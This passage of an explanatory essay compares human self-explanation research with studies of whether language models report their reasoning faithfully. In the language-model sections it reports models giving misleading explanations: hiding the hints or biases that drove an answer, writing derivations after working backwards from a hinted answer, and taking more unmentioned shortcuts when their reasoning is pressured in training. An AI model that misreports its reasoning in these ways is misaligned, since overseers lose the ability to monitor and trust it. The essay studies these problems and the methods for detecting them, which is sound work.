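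Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes with expert help. But the interviewer knew which cards had been swapped, and a participant who has spent half an hour recalling a face is likely to notice when a different one turns up. The interviews produced detailed descriptions, such as superimposing one face on the other like a tracing, but the researchers could not independently check their accuracy. The experiment does show that people can often recover a choice they would otherwise have lost, so failing to notice a swap under the usual conditions is poor evidence that the information was never there.

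### What counts as a process

Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows what he is attending to, what he currently feels and what he intends to do, and that this knowledge sometimes makes him a better judge of his own reasons than an observer. They count all of this as knowledge of mental content, not of mental process.

One of Nisbett and Wilson's examples is a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving, and they typically realised within 45 seconds that they could attach a weight to a cord and swing it. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had, and that the image may even have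 helped, but they consider it an intermediate result, not the process that solved the problem.

Smith and Miller complained that the article never defines the processes that people are supposed to be unable to report. Without a definition, the thesis is hard to falsify, because anything a person reports correctly can be reclassified as content. If "process" is defined narrowly enough, the thesis becomes almost trivially true. Nobody can describe how their brain retrieves their mother's maiden name, but people who ask for reasons aren't usually asking about processes of that kind.

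In 1980, the psychologist Anders Ericsson and the economist Herbert Simon proposed a more practical distinction. They argued that people can reliably report what they are paying attention to during a task, especially if they think aloud. Reports made soon afterwards can also be good, as long as the information is still in memory. People are less reliable when asked about something they never attended to, or when asked to explain their thoughts and not just state them, because they then have to infer the answer. On this view, the professor's report of monkeys is good data, and the shoppers' denials are to be expected, since they probably never thought "this pair is on the right".

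Nisbett and Wilson give conditions for accuracy similar to Ericsson and Simon's, but disagree with them about where the accuracy comes from. They expect people to be right when the real cause is plausible and easy to recall, and when there are few plausible but irrelevant causes to confuse it with. For example, a person who has just been hit by a stranger knows why he dislikes the stranger. They also expect accuracy where a profession teaches explicit rules, as with mechanics diagnosing an engine.

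### Choosing homes and films

The famous failures of self-explanation may show that people have no introspective access to their reasons, or that access fails under particular conditions. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence so far for the second answer. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the true weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices, and calculated how closely each person's reported weights matched the estimates.

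The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when such people were excluded. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. People were worse at identifying the overall rule they had followed, such as counting all the attributes they cared about equally. Between 35% and 47% got it exactly right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

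Morris and colleagues also ran a much tougher version of the observer comparison, in which observers saw every choice a person had made and earned more money for accurate answers. The people who had made the choices still did better, with an average correlation that was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that self-reports should generally be no more accurate than observers' judgements.

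That advantage could come from people's theories about themselves rather than from introspection. A person may know from past experience, for example, that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to the chooser did no better than other observers. But they accept that they have not ruled it out.

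The conditions also favoured accurate self-reports. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and a table listed the attributes. The questions covered only those attributes, so participants had no chance to overlook an influence like the position of the stockings. Morris and colleagues suggest adding a subtle visual cue that changes people's choices and testing whether they can report its effect.

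People outperform paid observers who have seen all of their choices, which would be hard to explain if people had no access to their reasons. The failures in the older experiments mostly involve influences that people had never considered or options that they had forgotten. The evidence suggests that people often know which considerations they deliberately weighed but are often wrong about what else affected them.

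### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers's theory could accommodate all of these results. He accepts that people are directly aware of what they see, feel, imagine and say to themselves. But he argues that they know their own beliefs, judgements and decisions only by interpreting these experiences, their behaviour and their circumstances, with the same ability they use to understand other people. On this view, the people in Morris's experiments did better than the observers because they had more to interpret. Someone who thinks "too small" while looking at a home has evidence about her reasons that no observer gets. When the evidence is misleading, she will confabulate, and this will feel no different from explaining herself correctly, because the interpreting is fast and unconscious.

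One reply, associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is that people can often detect their own attitudes directly and fall back on interpretation when that fails. Confabulation would then show only that people sometimes interpret themselves. Carruthers finds it suspicious that people cannot tell which method they are using.

Experiments like Morris's cannot settle this, since both theories predict that people will usually know more about their choices than observers do. Under both theories, people can also miss influences on their choices. A shopper who thought that one pair of stockings looked sheerer can report that judgement, whether she detects it directly or infers it from the thought, but neither method would reveal that the pair's position had influenced her.

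## Whether language models can report why they answered as they did

A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, will explain almost any answer when asked. Some researchers have compared these explanations with those of the left-brain interpreter. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) links Gazzaniga's work to models' written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same parallel in an appendix but calls it speculative.

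A language model can explain an answer it has already given, or write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. An experimenter can also ask it to report an internal state, such as how much weight it gives to size when it compares two flats. The timing of an explanation matters because one written after the answer cannot have caused it, whereas a chain of thought might have.

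### Explanations after the answer

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

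Claude described the standard method of doing the arithmetic, which is also what an outsider would have guessed. This is a bigger failure than leaving out low-level detail, which it may seem unfair to expect of a model, since nobody expects a person to describe what their neurons do during mental arithmetic.

Some of the explanations language models give are obviously wrong. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the rhythm, which Gemini could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan think it was imitating how human writers describe their work.

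One proposed definition counts a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. By this definition, if Claude had carried the one when adding two numbers, but said so only because textbooks describe addition that way, its explanation would have been correct but not introspective.

Comșa and Shanahan argue that another of their examples passes. A model's temperature setting controls how random its word choice is. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly estimated that the setting was low, because its recent responses had been consistent and unadventurous. At a high temperature, the same question produced a garbled denial that it had such a setting. The temperature had affected the text, which had affected the estimate, so the setting and the estimate were causally linked. But anyone who read the text could have made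 the same inference. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites later experiments in which models' estimates followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting. A causal link is therefore not enough to show privileged access.

Models can also be wrong about why their actions work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. The models often chose changes that helped but misidentified why they helped. In a second task, where the causes were easier to observe, they tended to diagnose the problem correctly but fail to fix it. The models were explaining events in a computer rather than their own choices, but the results suggest that a successful action is weak evidence for the explanation that comes with it.

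### Changing the cause and checking the explanation

A faithful explanation names the factors that caused the answer. Researchers can test for this by changing one factor and seeing whether the explanation mentions it.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, then answers them again with a hint added to each, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. The hint changes 40 of the answers, so a faithful explanation of any of those 40 should mention it. If only 10 explanations do, the model mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it mattered. The other 60 questions don't count because the model gave the same answers without the hint.

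This is a better test than psychologists can run on people, because a model can answer the same question with and without a hint and have no memory of the first time. Nisbett and Wilson could not tell which of their students would have said "Tide" anyway. Models usually choose their words partly at random, though, so a careful experimenter also checks how many answers change between two runs without a hint.

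Barez and colleagues review such tests on chains of thought. Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern but never mentioned it in their reasoning. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the pattern led to wrong answers. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

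Sometimes a model's written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer. When researchers gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, it wrote out a derivation ending in 4. The researchers examined its internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

But a figure such as 25% is not a general measure of how often a model's explanations are faithful. In another study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, so the rate depends heavily on the hints and the scoring. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the special training in reasoning, mentioned them only 7% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have argued that these tests overstate how often explanations are unfaithful, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.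 Even a high rate would not show that a model's explanations are faithful, since it could report using the hint and still misdescribe everything else.

Most of the models in these tests are also old, and it is unclear whether the problem shrinks as models improve. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that larger models explain themselves more faithfully on ordinary questions but also hide biases better.

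A model may have information that it omits from its explanation. Many of the people in Grassi and colleagues' choice-blindness experiment noticed a swap and said nothing, and training can produce something similar in models. In a small training run at Google that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). "Confabulation" is therefore an awkward word for what models do, because it implies sincerity and it is hard to say what would make a model's explanation sincere.

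### When the written reasoning does some of the work

P.S. explained the shovel after he had pointed to it. But a language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain of thought may help produce the answer, much as written working helps a person do long division.

Researchers can check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, a model wrote that 144 = 12 × 12 while finding the square root of 144. When the researchers deleted that step, the model still answered 12. In another case, a model wrongly calculated a side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the change, so anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different answer.

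These are easy problems, which a model may be able to solve without writing anything down. Several researchers argue that models need the intermediate steps on harder problems, so the text helps cause the answer. In that case, writing the steps is closer to thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon considered fairly reliable in people, than to explaining oneself afterwards.

On some tasks, a chain of thought that improves a model's answer probably also shows how the model reached it, but this is not always so. Models do better on certain problems when they can produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. Models trained on corrupted reasoning steps can also perform about as well as those trained on correct ones. The extra text may therefore help only by allowing more computation. When researchers edit a chain and the answer changes, the cause might be that the edited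 text is unlike anything the model would have written.

### Reporting decision weights

A model's stated reasons for an ordinary answer are hard to check because nobody has a full list of the causes. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this problem by creating the causes themselves. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each option had five attributes, such as a flat's size or ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The character always picked the option with the higher value of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅, where each x is the option's score on an attribute and each w is that attribute's weight.

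Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned (trained further) two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. These examples did not include the weights. Afterwards, the researchers had the models make new choices and used them to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
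| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, since the original models failed to, and they could not see their own choices when they reported them. Training the models to report accurately also helped them describe preferences they already had. They were almost as accurate as the people choosing homes in the study by Morris and colleagues, which used a similar method, though those people were reporting their own weights.

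Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that this is introspection. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models a description of Macbeth's tastes, which they could recall without examining how they decide. The experiment does not establish privileged access either, because anyone who had the 50 choices could have estimated the weights from them, and it did not compare the models with such an observer.

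According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. But a model could do this by working out its answer internally and then reporting some feature of it, which would not require access to the reasons for that answer.

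The second model might also have done worse just because it was a different kind of model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared very similar models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They tested 21 openly available models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model assigns a probability to any sentence, so log P(first) − log P(second) shows which sentence the model gives a higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was better English.

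If a model had privileged access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched a nearly identical model's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. One model's answers matched another's probabilities more closely the more alike the two models were, but being the same model added nothing. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

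This is good evidence against the idea that models consult their own probabilities whenever they answer questions about language. It is weaker evidence about self-reports in general, because a model could use what it has learned about grammar to judge accurately which sentence is better English, without introspecting.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Researchers can also test for access by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as text passes through its layers. They add a pattern that represents a concept, such as death, and check whether the model can detect it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found in 2025 that some Claude models sometimes could.

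In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They inserted a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether they had inserted anything. The wording of the conversation was fixed, so it contained no clues about the insertion.

At first the model almost always denied that there had been an insertion, with a 0.3% probability of a "yes" after an insertion and 0.2% otherwise. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might detect insertions, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. In the model's late layers, the signal for "yes" approached 100% after an insertion, then dropped sharply in the last few, so the model had information that its answer did not show.

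Other results make it less clear that the model was examining itself. The insertions also changed its answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, sometimes by more than they changed its answers about insertion. When the researchers asked a vaguer question, the most helpful document was meaningless filler. In a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the document about detecting insertions reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

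In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected that models in tests like Lindsey's notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. The models often reported an inserted thought anyway, and still could not distinguish these trials from ones with altered activations when the researchers offered both as possible answers.

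Pearson-Vogel and colleagues can reply that a vague sense of oddness would not reveal which concept someone had inserted. With the best prompt, the model's late layers picked out "programming" and "death" from a list of nine concepts most of the time, though never "cats" or "bread". But inserting the concept of death might make the word "death" more likely without the model representing that someone had inserted the concept.

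The clearest evidence that models can hold information without reporting it comes from *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers disturbed a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model to identify the sentence. Early in OLMo 3 32B's training, a simple classifier identified the sentence from the activations 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance (11.1%). By the end of training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

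So the model learned to report information that had long been available. But the disturbance was four times as large as a typical activation, and the classifier found the right sentence 37.2% of the time even before the network had any training. Reporting such an obvious trace is much easier than reporting, for example, why one chose a medical diagnosis. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed a later layer instead, the trained model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

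### Where the split-brain comparison breaks down

Claude's story about carrying the one resembles P.S.'s explanation in the chicken-and-shovel test, but the two may have been wrong for different reasons. Surgery had cut P.S.'s speaking hemisphere off from the snow scene, and coaching could not have restored the connection. A model's explanation comes from the same network as its answer, and the model can draw on stored results of its earlier computation as it writes the explanation. The Qwen experiment depended on this. Giving a model a document or some extra training can also make its reports much more accurate, which suggests that at least some of the information was available but unused.

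A language model may not have all the information about how it produced an answer in a usable form. Even people with intact brains can be wrong about why they chose something, as were the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. Barez and colleagues point out that models do many things in parallel, so an explanation, which is a single sequence of words, will usually leave some of them out. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes investigating what a self-report draws on by checking whether it shares computational structure with the model's decision. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has identified internal components that affect whether a model reports a disturbance and where the model says it occurred.

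Nisbett and Wilson's account fits models better than Gazzaniga's does, because none of these experiments is evidence that models have a special mechanism for producing explanations. Models learn to write explanations from text in which people explain themselves and each other, the same way they learn to write everything else.

### Using a second model to explain the first

The split-brain comparison works better when one system explains another. In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced natural language autoencoders, which put a model's activations into words. One adapted copy of the model turns an activation into a short English description, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which recover about 60–80% of the variation in activations.

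In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare this with both choice blindness and the interpreter. They argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description picks out the right activation. For example, a description might mention words like "sorry" and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the mention of those words, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

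Anthropic's own data give some support to the idea that the score rewards being close to the right subject. Removing true claims about the input text from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but false claims on a related subject helped more than unrelated ones. These differences were noisy. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training.

The describing copy is still better placed than P.S.'s left hemisphere was, because it receives part of the state it is explaining. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 treated English speakers as if they were Russian, its descriptions helped Anthropic trace the problem to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

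The Anthropic researchers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available when people most want them, such as when a model may be hiding an objective. They suggest editing the part of a description that covers what an activation does, then applying the resulting change in the reconstruction to the model's activations. In one of Anthropic's experiments, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme made the model end its line with "mouse" about half the time. This confirms that the activation affected the choice of rhyme. The same test is harder to interpret for a claim about a belief or a motive, because editing an instruction or a habit could have the same effect.
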